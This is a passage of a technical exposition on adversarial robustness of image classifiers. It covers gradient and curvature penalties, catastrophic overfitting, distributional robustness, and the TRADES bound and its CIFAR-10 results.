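*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) derives this formula and explains why the dual norm appears. The attacker fits the perturbation to the gradient, so the effects of all coordinates add up, whereas under random noise they would mostly cancel. Under an $\ell_\infty$ attack the penalty is $\varepsilon\|g\|_1$, and a single signed gradient step of size $\varepsilon$ attains it. This step is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues.

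For a linear classifier, $\|g\|_*$ equals $\|w\|_*$ times the steepness of the loss at the current margin. With cross-entropy and natural logarithms, that steepness is $1-p_y$, so examples the classifier gets right with high confidence add little to the penalty. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on clean and attacked inputs in equal parts, and Simon-Gabriel and colleagues show that this halves the penalty's weight to $\varepsilon/2$.

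The formula also suggests why image networks are fragile before any training. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that, for a wide class of architectures, the $\ell_1$ norm of the gradient at random initialisation grows as the square root of the number of input values. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, so the same change per pixel should raise the loss about seven times as much.

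### When the estimate becomes an upper bound

The first-order estimate is too low if the loss curves upwards around $x$ and too high if it curves downwards. Turning it into an upper bound requires a limit on how far the loss departs from its linear approximation, and there are three common ways to state this limit.

- **Curvature.** If $u^\top H u\le C$ for every direction $u$ of norm one and every point of the perturbation set, the dropped term is at most $\tfrac12C\varepsilon^2$. The worst-case loss is then at most $\ell(x)+\varepsilon\|g\|_*+\tfrac12C\varepsilon^2$.
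- **Linearity error.** Let $\gamma(\varepsilon,x)$ be the largest absolute difference between the loss and its linear approximation in the perturbation set. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, use the bound $\ell(x)+\varepsilon\|g\|_*+\gamma(\varepsilon,x)$, which follows directly from the definition.
- **Lipschitz constant.** The loss cannot rise by more than $\varepsilon$ times its steepest slope in the perturbation set. Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, prove a bound of this form for the logistic loss at any radius, with the largest dual norm of the score's gradient in place of its value at $x$.

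A one-dimensional example shows how much these differ. Let the loss at distance $\delta$ from the input be

$$\ell(x+\delta)=0.1+0.1\,\delta+0.9\,\delta^2-\delta^3 .$$

The slope at the input is 0.1, so a signed gradient step moves to the right.

| Quantity | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean loss | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Loss after one signed step of size ε | 0.118 | 0.100 |
| First-order estimate | 0.110 | 0.200 |
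| True worst-case loss | 0.118 | 1.900 |
| Bound from the linearity error | 0.120 | 2.100 |
| Bound from the curvature | 0.122 | 4.100 |
| Bound from the steepest slope | 0.125 | 4.800 |

At the small radius all the numbers nearly agree, and the signed step finds the worst case. At the large radius the worst case lies on the left, which the gradient at $x$ does not indicate. The first-order estimate misses nearly all of the increase, and two of the bounds are more than twice the true value. PGD with small steps does only somewhat better than a single step. It reaches the true maximum from about 47% of random starting points and a lower peak, with a loss of 0.27, from the rest.

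None of the three limits is easy to compute for a large network, because each is a maximum over the perturbation set. Networks with ReLU activations also have no useful curvature. Their scores are piecewise linear, so the second derivative is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the kinks. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, therefore use the largest error of the first-order estimate over all inputs, written $\omega(\varepsilon)$, which needs no second derivatives.

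### Penalising the gradient

The idea of penalising input gradients is older than research on adversarial examples. *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) traces it to a 1992 method by Drucker and Le Cun called double backpropagation, and applies it to cross-entropy:

$$\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big(\ell(x_i)+\lambda\|\nabla_x\ell(x_i)\|_2^2\Big).$$

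This penalty squares the norm, unlike the first-order formula, because it corresponds to a different attacker. Suppose that, instead of being limited to a fixed radius, the attacker maximises the loss minus a function $h(\delta)$ of the perturbation. *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2024) shows that, to first order, the penalty is then $\max_\delta\{g\cdot\delta-h(\delta)\}$, the convex conjugate of $h$ evaluated at $g$. If $h$ is zero inside the perturbation set and infinite outside it, the penalty is $\varepsilon\|g\|_*$. If $h(\delta)=\|\delta\|^2/(2\tau)$, the penalty is $\tfrac{\tau}{2}\|g\|_*^2$.

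A small gradient does not make a classifier robust by itself. Let $m(x)$ be the score of the true class minus the highest other score. Finlay and Oberman prove that no perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ can change a correct prediction if

$$\varepsilon\|\nabla m(x)\|_*+\omega(\varepsilon)< m(x),$$

where $\omega$ now measures the error of the linear approximation to $-m$. Dividing all scores by ten makes the gradient ten times smaller, but it does the same to $m$ and $\omega$, so the condition is no easier to satisfy. Some defences that appeared to work by shrinking gradients had only masked them in this way. In practice Finlay and Oberman estimate $\omega$ from samples, so their robustness figures are heuristic and not certificates.

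They report that training with a squared gradient penalty is competitive with PGD adversarial training, although they concede that earlier gradient penalties were not. Their main practical contribution is a faster way to train with the penalty. Double backpropagation differentiates the network twice, which is too slow for large models. They instead estimate the gradient's norm from the change in loss after a small step along the gradient, which let them train on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, in 33 hours on four consumer graphics cards.

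The linear approximation quickly becomes less useful as perturbations grow. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) computes perturbations from a linearisation of the trained network, using computation equivalent to 2.8 PGD steps per epoch. The resulting models are as robust as models trained with 40 PGD steps only while the perturbation's $\ell_2$ norm stays below 1.2% of the input's norm. They match three-step training up to 2% and are less robust beyond that. On an image whose root mean square pixel value is half the maximum, changing every value by the usual 8/255 produces a perturbation of about 6% of the image's norm.

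### Penalising the curvature

If the error of the linear approximation is the problem, training could reduce that error directly. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, first observed that adversarial training already does so. They fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 network on adversarial examples for 20 epochs, which sharply reduced the second derivatives of the loss around test images. At a radius of 4 levels, accuracy rose from 38.0% to 61.0% under FGSM and from 0.2% to 56.9% under 20-step PGD. The fine-tuned network's accuracy is similar under both attacks, as expected if the loss is nearly linear, because one step then finds almost the worst perturbation.

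Their theory models the loss as a quadratic function. Let $c$ be the amount by which the loss must rise before the prediction changes, and $\nu$ the largest eigenvalue of $H$. The smallest successful $\ell_2$ perturbation then has a length of at least

$$\frac{\|g\|_2}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{2\nu c}{\|g\|_2^2}}-1\right).$$

With $\|g\|_2=1$ and $c=1$, this minimum approaches 1 as the curvature approaches 0, and it is 0.5 at a curvature of 4 and 0.33 at a curvature of 12. The bound is exact when the gradient points in the direction of greatest curvature. The two directions were nearly aligned in the fine-tuned network, where the average cosine between them was 0.90, compared with 0.43 before fine-tuning.

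Their method, CURE, adds the penalty

$$\|\nabla\ell(x+hz)-\nabla\ell(x)\|_2^2,$$

where $z$ is the sign vector of the gradient scaled to length one and $h$ is a small step. The penalty is large if the gradient changes along the direction that an attacker would take. It needs two backward passes, whereas a strong PGD attack needs about ten.

CURE made networks much more robust, but less so than adversarial training did. Under 20-step PGD at 8/255, the two CURE networks reached 36.3% and 41.4% accuracy, against 43.7% and 45.8% for adversarially trained networks of the same designs. Using AutoAttack, Croce and Hein later measured lower accuracies of 33.70% and 38.50% for the CURE networks, compared with 44.04% for the network by Mądry and colleagues. Low curvature therefore seems to account for much of what adversarial training achieves. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attribute the remaining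 difference either to effects beyond second order or to poor tuning of $h$ and the penalty weight.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Based on the first-order approximation, one can do adversarial training with little computation by taking a single signed step of size $\varepsilon$ and training on the result. This would be exact if the loss were linear over the perturbation set, but training changes the loss, and nothing in the procedure keeps it linear. In the one-dimensional example at $\varepsilon=1$, the signed step reaches a point with a loss of 0.1, no higher than the clean loss, although the worst case is 1.9. A network flexible enough to make its loss nonlinear in this way can lower the training objective without becoming robust.

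This happens in practice. Networks trained with one step can lose all their robustness to stronger attacks suddenly in the middle of training, which researchers call catastrophic overfitting. (Robust overfitting is a different phenomenon, in which robust risk rises on test data but keeps falling on training data.) Qin and colleagues trained the same CIFAR-10 architecture with different numbers of PGD steps and then attacked each network strongly at 8/255:

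| PGD steps in training | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 84.4% |
| 2 | 0.0% | 83.7% |
| 4 | 45.9% | 87.7% |
| 8 | 46.0% | 87.2% |
| 16 | 46.1% | 86.8% |

The collapse is barely visible in clean accuracy but shows in the linearity error $\gamma$, which was on the order of 10 for the networks trained with one or two steps and 0.1 for the others. For scale, a cross-entropy loss of 10 corresponds to a probability of about 0.00005 for the true class. The linear approximation is thus reasonable for networks trained against a stronger attack but can fail completely for networks trained with the attack derived from it.

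Single-step training does not always collapse. Wong, Rice and Kolter started the step from a random point of the perturbation set and stopped training before robustness collapsed. Croce and Hein measured 43.21% robust accuracy for the resulting CIFAR-10 network, less than one percentage point below that of the network by Mądry and colleagues. However, a random start only delays the collapse, which can return with larger radii or longer training.

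Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed a remedy that targets the cause. Their gradient-alignment penalty is

$$1-\cos\big(\nabla\ell(x),\,\nabla\ell(x+\eta)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is a random point of the perturbation set relative to $x$. It is zero when both gradients point the same way, as they do for a linear loss, and 2 when they point in opposite directions. In the one-dimensional example the slope at a random point has the opposite sign to the slope at $x$ about 24% of the time at $\varepsilon=0.1$ and about 65% of the time at $\varepsilon=1$, so the average penalty rises from about 0.5 to 1.3. Unlike a gradient penalty, it puts no pressure on the size of the gradient, which the single-step attack already controls as long as the loss stays close to linear.

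### Local linearisation

Qin and colleagues penalise the linearity error itself. Their local linearity regulariser (LLR) uses a few steps of gradient ascent to find the perturbation $\delta_{\text{LLR}}$ at which the loss departs furthest from its linear approximation, and then minimises

$$\ell(x)+\lambda\,\gamma(\varepsilon,x)+\mu\,|\delta_{\text{LLR}}\cdot g| .$$

The two penalties correspond to the two terms of the bound, but the penalised loss is not guaranteed to be an upper bound. The search may miss the largest error, $\delta_{\text{LLR}}$ need not be the perturbation that maximises $|\delta\cdot g|$, and Qin and colleagues tune $\lambda$ and $\mu$ freely. They also argue that the first penalty is nearly sufficient alone. If a certain quadratic model of the cross-entropy loss is accurate, then $|\delta\cdot g|\le\sqrt{2\gamma/p_y}$ for every allowed $\delta$, so a small linearity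 error makes the gradient term small too. A network trained with only this penalty and a two-step search had 44.50% robust accuracy, whereas two-step adversarial training ended at zero.

To make the comparison fair, they retrained the competing methods with the same architecture and a smooth activation function. The table gives the results for their two strongest attacks. The untargeted attack raises the score of whichever wrong class currently scores highest, and the stronger multi-targeted attack tries every wrong class in turn.

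| Training method (CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255) | Clean | Untargeted | Multi-targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 85.11% | 53.96% | 48.79% |
| CURE | 84.31% | 47.28% | 45.43% |
| LLR | 86.83% | 52.99% | 51.13% |

Adversarial training ranks first and LLR second under the weaker attack. Under the stronger attack, adversarial training loses about five points and LLR about two, which puts LLR first. Qin and colleagues suspect some gradient masking in the adversarially trained network.

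Croce and Hein confirmed the LLR result with AutoAttack. They measured a robust accuracy of 52.84% for a larger LLR network, compared with the reported 52.81%, the only case in which AutoAttack did not lower the published figure. But LLR lost its earlier advantage over adversarial training, as an adversarially trained network by Rice and colleagues reached 53.42% in the same evaluation. The networks differ in more than the training method, so the 0.6-point difference does not show which method is better.

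On ImageNet at 4/255, LLR with two search steps reached 47.0% robust accuracy, against 39.7% for adversarial training with 30 steps, and training took 7 hours instead of 36 on the same hardware. Both accuracies were measured on 1,000 test images with only the untargeted attack. At 16/255, both methods reached about 6% robust accuracy, but LLR's clean accuracy fell to 51.2%, compared with 64.1% for adversarial training. Forcing a loss to be linear over such a large region evidently reduces the network's accuracy substantially.

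### Moving the whole data distribution

Another way to derive these penalties is to let the attacker replace the data distribution $P$ with a nearby distribution $Q$. The Wasserstein distance of order $p$ measures how far inputs must move to turn $P$ into $Q$. It is the $p$-th root of the average $p$-th power of the distances moved, minimised over all ways of turning $P$ into $Q$. At order $\infty$, the largest distance moved replaces this root. *Regularization for Adversarial Robust Learning* (Wang, Gao and Xie, 2024) starts from the fact that ordinary adversarial training is the order-$\infty$ case, where the limit on movement applies to each input separately. At finite orders the limit applies to an average over inputs, so the attacker can move some inputs further by moving others less.

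For finite $p$, a duality theorem replaces the search over distributions with a separate search for each input:

$$\sup_{W_p(Q,P)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(x)]=\inf_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda\varepsilon^p+\mathbb{E}_P\Big[\sup_{x'}\big(\ell(x')-\lambda\|x'-x\|^p\big)\Big]\Big\}.$$

The variable $\lambda$ sets the penalty on the distance the attacker moves an input. When $\lambda$ is large, the attacker hardly moves any input, but the term $\lambda\varepsilon^p$ is large. The infimum is reached at the value of $\lambda$ for which the attacker uses exactly the budget.

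Replacing the loss with its linear approximation gives the penalty $\varepsilon\,\big(\mathbb{E}\|g\|_*^q\big)^{1/q}$ with $1/p+1/q=1$. Suppose that the data consist of two inputs whose gradients have dual norms 0 and 2, and that $\varepsilon=0.1$:

| Order | What the attacker must keep below ε | First-order penalty | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ | Largest distance | ε × mean gradient norm | 0.10 |
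| 2 | Root mean square distance | ε × root mean square gradient norm | 0.14 |
| 1 | Mean distance | ε × largest gradient norm | 0.20 |

At orders 1 and 2, the attacker leaves the first input unchanged and uses the whole budget on the second. Gao, Chen and Kleywegt established the correspondence for general losses and called it variation regularisation.

At order 1, an upper bound holds without approximation. If the loss has Lipschitz constant $L$ and each unit of distance an input moves is penalised by at least $L$, moving the input cannot increase the penalised loss. The worst-case loss is therefore at most the clean loss plus $\varepsilon L$. For a linear classifier with hinge loss, $L=\|w\|_*$, which is the penalty that support vector machines add outside the loss. For a neural network, $L$ is the steepest slope of the loss anywhere in input space, and the bound can be very loose.

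Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi used order 2 and fixed the price in advance instead of the budget. With Euclidean distance and curvature at most $C$, the attacker's problem is concave once $\lambda>C/2$, so gradient ascent solves it reliably. Under the same condition, the quadratic-cost bound of Finlay and Oberman becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sup_{x'}\big(\ell(x')-\lambda\|x'-x\|_2^2\big)\Big]\le\mathbb{E}\Big[\ell(x)+\frac{\|g\|_2^2}{4\lambda-2C}\Big].$$

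This is a true upper bound, and its penalty weight includes the curvature. However, a high penalty on perturbation size keeps the perturbations small, and Wang and colleagues consider the method unsuitable for large ones.

Their own proposal keeps the fixed radius but makes the attacker spread each input over its perturbation set, at a cost $\eta$ times the divergence from a uniform spread. In one version the worst-case loss becomes

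$$\eta\,\log\,\mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[\exp(\ell(x')/\eta)\big],$$

with $x'$ uniform on the perturbation set. This is a smooth quantity that approaches the maximum as $\eta$ shrinks and the plain average as $\eta$ grows. Wang and colleagues prove that when $\varepsilon$ and $\eta$ both tend to zero, the penalty depends on their ratio. If $\eta$ vanishes faster, the penalty is the familiar $\varepsilon\|g\|_*$. If $\varepsilon$ vanishes faster, the penalty is proportional to the variance of the first-order change in loss under uniform noise. For an $\ell_\infty$ perturbation set this variance gives $\varepsilon^2\|g\|_2^2/(6\eta)$, so the Euclidean norm replaces the $\ell_1$ norm because the attacker's perturbation is now close to random. Both limits concern small radii and smooth losses, as the Taylor expansion does.

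### A penalty on the length of the decision boundary

All these penalties act on a surrogate loss. If we count errors instead, adversarial training minimises natural risk plus boundary risk at every radius $\varepsilon$. Bungert, García Trillos and Murray showed that, for two classes, the boundary risk is $\varepsilon$ times a kind of perimeter of the region $A$ where the classifier predicts "+".

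Boundary errors are positive examples in $A$ from which the attacker can reach the outside, and negative examples outside $A$ from which the attacker can reach the inside. Together they fill a thin strip along the decision boundary. If the data have a smooth density within each class and the boundary is smooth, then for small $\varepsilon$

$$R_{\text{bdy}}\approx\varepsilon\int_{\partial A}(p_++p_-)\,\|n\|_*\,dS .$$

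Here $p_+$ is the density of positive examples just inside the boundary, $p_-$ is the density of negative examples just outside it, and $n$ is a vector of Euclidean length one perpendicular to the boundary. The factor $\|n\|_*$ is the farthest an attack of size one can push an input perpendicular to the boundary. It is always 1 for $\ell_2$ attacks, and for $\ell_\infty$ attacks it is smallest where the boundary is perpendicular to a coordinate axis.

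Suppose inputs are spread evenly over a unit square, the classifier makes no natural errors, and $\varepsilon=0.01$. If the decision boundary is a straight vertical line, the strip extends 0.01 to each side and the boundary risk is 2%. If the boundary zigzags from bottom to top at 45 degrees, it is 1.41 times as long, and the boundary risk is about 2.8% under $\ell_2$ attacks and 4% under $\ell_\infty$ attacks. Adversarial training therefore favours short, smooth boundaries over those that wind around individual examples. Because the perimeter is weighted by the density of the data, a boundary in an empty gap wider than $2\varepsilon$ adds no penalty, whatever its shape, as long as it stays more than $\varepsilon$ from the data.

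This result covers every possible decision region, but a network can represent only some of them, and gradient descent reaches even fewer. The perimeter is also no easier to minimise than the robust risk, because for a finite sample both are counts of errors. A trainable objective therefore needs a smooth replacement for the boundary risk.

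## How does TRADES derive a regularised objective from a bound?

TRADES (TRadeoff-inspired Adversarial DEfense via Surrogate-loss minimization) replaces the boundary risk with a surrogate loss that compares the network's outputs on the clean and attacked inputs. Zhang and colleagues derived this penalty from an upper bound on the robust risk for two classes, then altered it in several ways to train networks on ten classes.

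### A case where natural and robust risk conflict

The trade-off in the name comes from an example in which the classifier with the lowest natural risk has the highest possible robust risk. Inputs are spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1, which is divided into stripes of width $\varepsilon$ with labels alternating between − and +.

The Bayes classifier, which is the classifier with the lowest natural risk, follows the stripes and has a natural risk of 0. But every input lies within $\varepsilon$ of a stripe with the other label, so the attacker can change every prediction, and the robust risk is 1. A classifier that always predicts + is wrong on half the inputs, but no attack can change its answer, so both its risks are 1/2. No classifier has a lower robust risk here.

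The example violates the usual assumption that the true label is constant within the perturbation set, because moving an input into the next stripe changes its true label. It proves that the two risks, as defined, can conflict, but leaves open whether they do for photographs. Zhang and colleagues take it as a reason to bound natural risk and boundary risk separately, so that a weight can balance them.

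### Classification-calibrated losses

The bound on the natural risk uses a theory by Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe, which involves no attacker. Suppose that an input has the label + with probability $\eta$ and that the classifier gives it the score $\alpha$. With a surrogate loss $\varphi$ of the margin, the expected loss on this input is

$$C_\eta(\alpha)=\eta\,\varphi(\alpha)+(1-\eta)\,\varphi(-\alpha).$$

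Let $H(\eta)$ be the smallest expected loss over all scores, and $H^-(\eta)$ the smallest over scores that are zero or favour the less likely label. The loss is classification-calibrated if $H^-(\eta)>H(\eta)$ whenever $\eta\ne 1/2$. A score that minimises the expected value of a calibrated loss on an input therefore always favours the more likely label. The loss $\max\{-\alpha,0\}$ is not calibrated, because a score of 0 minimises its expected value for every $\eta$.

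The $\psi$-transform measures how much surrogate loss a wrong prediction costs. Predicting the less likely label raises the error probability by $\theta=|2\eta-1|$ and the expected loss by at least

$$\tilde\psi(\theta)=H^-\Big(\frac{1+\theta}{2}\Big)-H\Big(\frac{1+\theta}{2}\Big).$$

The transform $\psi$ is the largest convex function that nowhere exceeds $\tilde\psi$. Convexity extends the inequality from one input to the average over all inputs:

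$$\psi\big(R_{\text{nat}}(f)-R_{\text{nat}}^*\big)\le R_\varphi(f)-R_\varphi^* .$$

Here $R_\varphi(f)$ is the average surrogate loss on clean inputs, and the starred quantities are the lowest values any classifier can reach. Applying $\psi^{-1}$ to both sides gives an upper bound on the excess natural risk.

For the hinge loss at $\eta=0.8$, a score $\alpha$ between −1 and 1 has expected loss $0.8(1-\alpha)+0.2(1+\alpha)=1-0.6\alpha$. The minimum is 0.4, at $\alpha=1$. Among scores that are not positive, the minimum is 1, at $\alpha=0$. The difference is 0.6, which equals the rise in error probability from 0.2 to 0.8. The two quantities are also equal for other values of $\eta$, so $\psi(\theta)=\theta$. For some other losses the guarantee is much weaker, as the last column shows.

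| Loss | φ(α) | ψ(θ) | Bound on excess natural risk when excess loss is 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | $\max\{1-\alpha,0\}$ | $\theta$ | 0.01 |
| Sigmoid | $1-\tanh(\alpha)$ | $\theta$ | 0.01 |
| Exponential | $e^{-\alpha}$ | $1-\sqrt{1-\theta^2}$ | 0.14 |
| Logistic | $\log_2(1+e^{-\alpha})$ | $\tfrac12(1-\theta)\log_2(1-\theta)+\tfrac12(1+\theta)\log_2(1+\theta)$ | 0.12 |

### The upper bound and its proof

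Theorem 3.1 of Zhang and colleagues states that, for any calibrated non-negative loss with $\varphi(0)\ge1$, any distribution, any classifier and any $\lambda>0$,

$$R_{\text{rob}}(f)-R_{\text{nat}}^*\le\psi^{-1}\big(R_\varphi(f)-R_\varphi^*\big)+\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{X'\in B(X,\varepsilon)}\varphi\big(f(X)f(X')/\lambda\big)\Big].$$

The expectation on the right is the robustness penalty. It contains no label, only the product of the scores at the clean and the attacked input, which is negative when the attack changes the prediction. The proof has three steps:

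1. The robust risk is the natural risk plus the boundary risk, and calibration bounds the excess natural risk by the $\psi^{-1}$ term.
2. The boundary risk is at most the flip probability, meaning the probability that some allowed change alters the prediction, whether or not the prediction was right.
3. When the prediction flips, the product of scores is negative. There $\varphi$ is at least 1, as is true of every loss in the table, so the penalty is at least the flip probability.

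The bound counts some inputs twice when the flip probability replaces the boundary risk. In the six-point example, the classifier with threshold −1.2 misclassifies the points at −2 and −0.5, and both lie within 1 of the threshold. Its boundary risk is 0 but its flip probability is 2/6, so the bound counts both points once as natural errors and again as flips.

For the hinge loss, calibration only tightens a bound that holds without it. The hinge loss is always at least the 0-1 loss, so $R_{\text{rob}}(f)$ is at most $R_\varphi(f)$ plus the penalty. Since $R_\varphi^*=2R_{\text{nat}}^*$ for the hinge loss (0.4 against 0.2 in the calculation above), the theorem improves on this simpler bound by exactly $R_{\text{nat}}^*$, which is zero if the input determines the label.

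Even the best classifier may have a substantial flip probability. For a family of symmetric distributions with independent coordinates, Zhang and colleagues prove that this probability grows at least linearly with the radius $\varepsilon$, when $\varepsilon$ is small, for any classifier that predicts each class half the time. A suitably scaled Gaussian with a flat decision boundary attains the smallest growth rate.

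### What λ does to the bound

Because the theorem holds for every $\lambda$, the best bound for a given classifier comes from the $\lambda$ with the smallest penalty. For the six points, the threshold at 0 and the hinge loss, the boundary risk is 0.33 and the penalty is:

| λ | Penalty |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.15 |
| 0.75 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 0.98 |

A large $\lambda$ shrinks every product towards 0, where the hinge loss is 1, so the penalty approaches 1 for any classifier. A small $\lambda$ magnifies the products, so inputs that the attacker cannot flip have a hinge loss of 0, while each input it does flip has a loss above 3 at $\lambda=0.1$.

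The smallest penalty, 0.44, plus the clean hinge loss of 0.65 gives a bound of 1.09. The min-max objective gave 1.23, and the true robust risk is 0.50. For the threshold at −1.2, the best choice of $\lambda$ gives a bound of 0.96, compared with 0.98 from the min-max objective and a true robust risk of 0.33. The TRADES bound is tighter than the min-max objective for both classifiers, but it is still more than twice the robust risk.

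During training, $\lambda$ also determines which classifier minimises the objective. In the striped example, the minimiser approaches the Bayes classifier as $\lambda$ grows and the constant classifier as $\lambda$ shrinks.

### How tight is the bound?

Zhang and colleagues describe their bound as the tightest possible one that holds uniformly over all distributions and classifiers. Theorem 3.2 makes this precise for losses that tend to 0 at large margins. Write $P$ for the penalty. For any $\theta$ between 0 and 1 and any tolerance $\xi>0$, there are a distribution, a classifier and a $\lambda$ such that $R_{\text{rob}}(f)-R_{\text{nat}}^*=\theta$ and

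$$\psi(\theta-P)\le R_\varphi(f)-R_\varphi^*\le\psi(\theta-P)+\xi .$$

The theorem guarantees that such a case exists, but not that the bound is tight for any particular trained classifier. The proof uses an unusual classifier that predicts − for every input. Suppose that every input has the label + with probability 0.8 and that the score is always −0.01. The natural and robust risks are both 0.8, which exceeds the lowest natural risk by 0.6. The average hinge loss is 1.006 and its lowest possible value is 0.4, so the excess loss is 0.606. At $\lambda=0.0001$ the penalty is exactly 0. The bound is therefore 0.606, while the true difference between the robust risk and the lowest natural risk is 0.6. A score closer to 0 narrows the gap further.

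No attack can change a constant prediction, so the boundary risk in this construction is zero. Theorem 3.2 therefore rules out replacing $\psi^{-1}$ with a smaller function, but does not show how far the penalty exceeds the boundary risk when that risk is positive.

Zhang and colleagues compared the bound with the robust risk in an experiment on MNIST. They trained a small convolutional network to distinguish the digits 1 and 3, using the hinge loss and an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. An ordinarily trained network made no errors and had zero loss, so they set $R_{\text{nat}}^*$ and $R_\varphi^*$ to zero. At $\lambda=2$ the robust risk was 0.0057 and the bound was 0.0124. Across the four values of $\lambda$ they tried, the bound was between 1.9 and 2.2 times the robust risk.

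These gaps are very small in absolute terms, as Zhang and colleagues say, but a bound of twice the risk is informative only when the risk is low. If the same ratio held for a classifier with a robust risk of 50%, the bound would be 100%. The average hinge loss at $\lambda=2$ was only 0.0007, so almost all the slack came from the penalty. Both sides of the comparison also depend on a PGD attack that may have missed the worst case, so the measured gap is an estimate.

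### From the theorem to the algorithm

For two classes, the theorem suggests minimising

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\varphi(f(X)Y)+\max_{X'\in B(X,\varepsilon)}\varphi\big(f(X)f(X')/\lambda\big)\Big].$$

The objective that researchers minimise in practice, as Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, state it, is

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\mathrm{CE}\big(p_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)+\frac1\lambda\max_{x'\in B(x_i,\varepsilon)}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x_i)\,\|\,p_\theta(x')\big)\Big].$$

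Here $p_\theta(x)$ is the vector of class probabilities, CE is cross-entropy, and $\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)=\sum_j p_j\log(p_j/q_j)$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only if the two vectors are equal. This formula and the way researchers train with it differ from the theorem in five ways.

1. **Dropping ψ⁻¹.** Zhang and colleagues leave it out for simplicity and rely on $\lambda$ to make up for it. With the hinge loss this changes nothing. With the logistic loss it changes the relative weight of the two terms, but the two-class objective remains an upper bound on the robust risk because $\varphi$ is never below the error count.

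2. **Tuning λ outside the loss.** In the theorem, $\lambda$ divides the product of scores, and every value gives a valid bound. In the algorithm, $1/\lambda$ multiplies the whole penalty, so a value below 1 can push the penalty below the flip probability. Zhang and colleagues chose $1/\lambda$ by experiment and used 1 and 6 in their main tests.

3. **Comparing probability vectors.** Zhang and colleagues replace $\varphi$ with a multi-class calibrated loss such as cross-entropy, but prove no multi-class version of the theorem. The KL divergence equals the cross-entropy between the two vectors minus the entropy of the clean prediction, and this subtraction matters. If the clean probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49 and the attack reverses them, the cross-entropy in bits is just above 1, whereas the divergence is about 0.001. A divergence penalty can therefore be almost zero when the prediction flips.

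4. **Searching with PGD.** On CIFAR-10, training uses ten steps of size 0.007 within a radius of 0.031. The divergence has its minimum at the clean input, where its gradient is zero, so the attack has to start from a slightly noisy copy. Any maximum that PGD misses makes the penalty too small.

5. **Averaging over a sample.** As in ordinary training, a sample replaces the population, but the penalty needs no labels, so additional unlabelled inputs can improve its estimate. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) applies it in this way to inputs whose only labels are another model's predictions.

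The switch to the KL divergence weakens the whole objective as a bound less than it weakens the penalty alone, because an uncertain clean prediction also has a high cross-entropy on the true label. With $1/\lambda=6$ and logarithms to base 2, the smallest sum of the cross-entropy and the weighted KL penalty for an input with a robust error is about 0.90. It occurs when the network gives the true class a probability of 57% on the clean input and just under 50% on the attacked one. Dividing the objective by 0.90 would restore an upper bound on the robust risk, provided that the inner maximum is exact. At $1/\lambda=1$ the smallest sum is about 0.60.

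### Results on CIFAR-10

Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network, with different weights on the penalty and measured its robust accuracy under 20-step PGD. The last column shows an estimate of the boundary risk.

| 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% | 64.8% |
| 0.4 | 87.9% | 41.5% | 46.4% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% | 42.3% |
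| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% | 37.0% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% | 31.1% |

The penalty reduces the boundary risk, but with diminishing returns. Raising $1/\lambda$ from 0.1 to 1 adds 18 points of robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy by 4 points. Raising it from 1 to 5 adds 6 points of robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy by another 5. In the same experiment on MNIST, clean accuracy falls by only a quarter of a point over the whole range.

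For the main comparison, Zhang and colleagues used a larger network with the architecture of Mądry and colleagues, and retrained three other regularisation methods on it.

| Training objective | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES, 1/λ = 6 | 84.92% | 56.61% |
| TRADES, 1/λ = 1 | 88.64% | 49.14% |
| PGD adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.30% | 47.04% |
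| Clean loss plus loss on attacked inputs | 85.25% | 45.89% |
| Clean loss plus change in output under Gaussian noise | 94.64% | 0.15% |
| Clean loss plus squared gradient penalty | 95.34% | 0% |

At $1/\lambda=1$, TRADES had higher clean and robust accuracy than adversarial training. At $1/\lambda=6$, its robust accuracy was 9.6 points higher than adversarial training's, but its clean accuracy was 2.4 points lower. The Gaussian-noise method also penalises differences between the outputs on clean and changed inputs, but it picks the changed input at random instead of searching for the worst one. Its robust accuracy was 0.15%, which suggests that smooth outputs under typical perturbations provide almost no protection against an attacker.

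Running PGD for 1,000 steps lowered the stronger TRADES network's robust accuracy only from 56.61% to 56.43%. Croce and Hein found more errors with AutoAttack, measuring 53.08% for the released TRADES network and 44.04% for the network of Mądry and colleagues, so the lead shrank only slightly, to 9.0 points. The two networks were trained separately with different attack settings, so the objective may not account for the entire difference.

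The method also won the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, where other teams attacked each entry using only its predicted labels. On average, they needed perturbations 11.41% larger to fool the winning entry than the runner-up.

### The comparison with adversarial logit pairing

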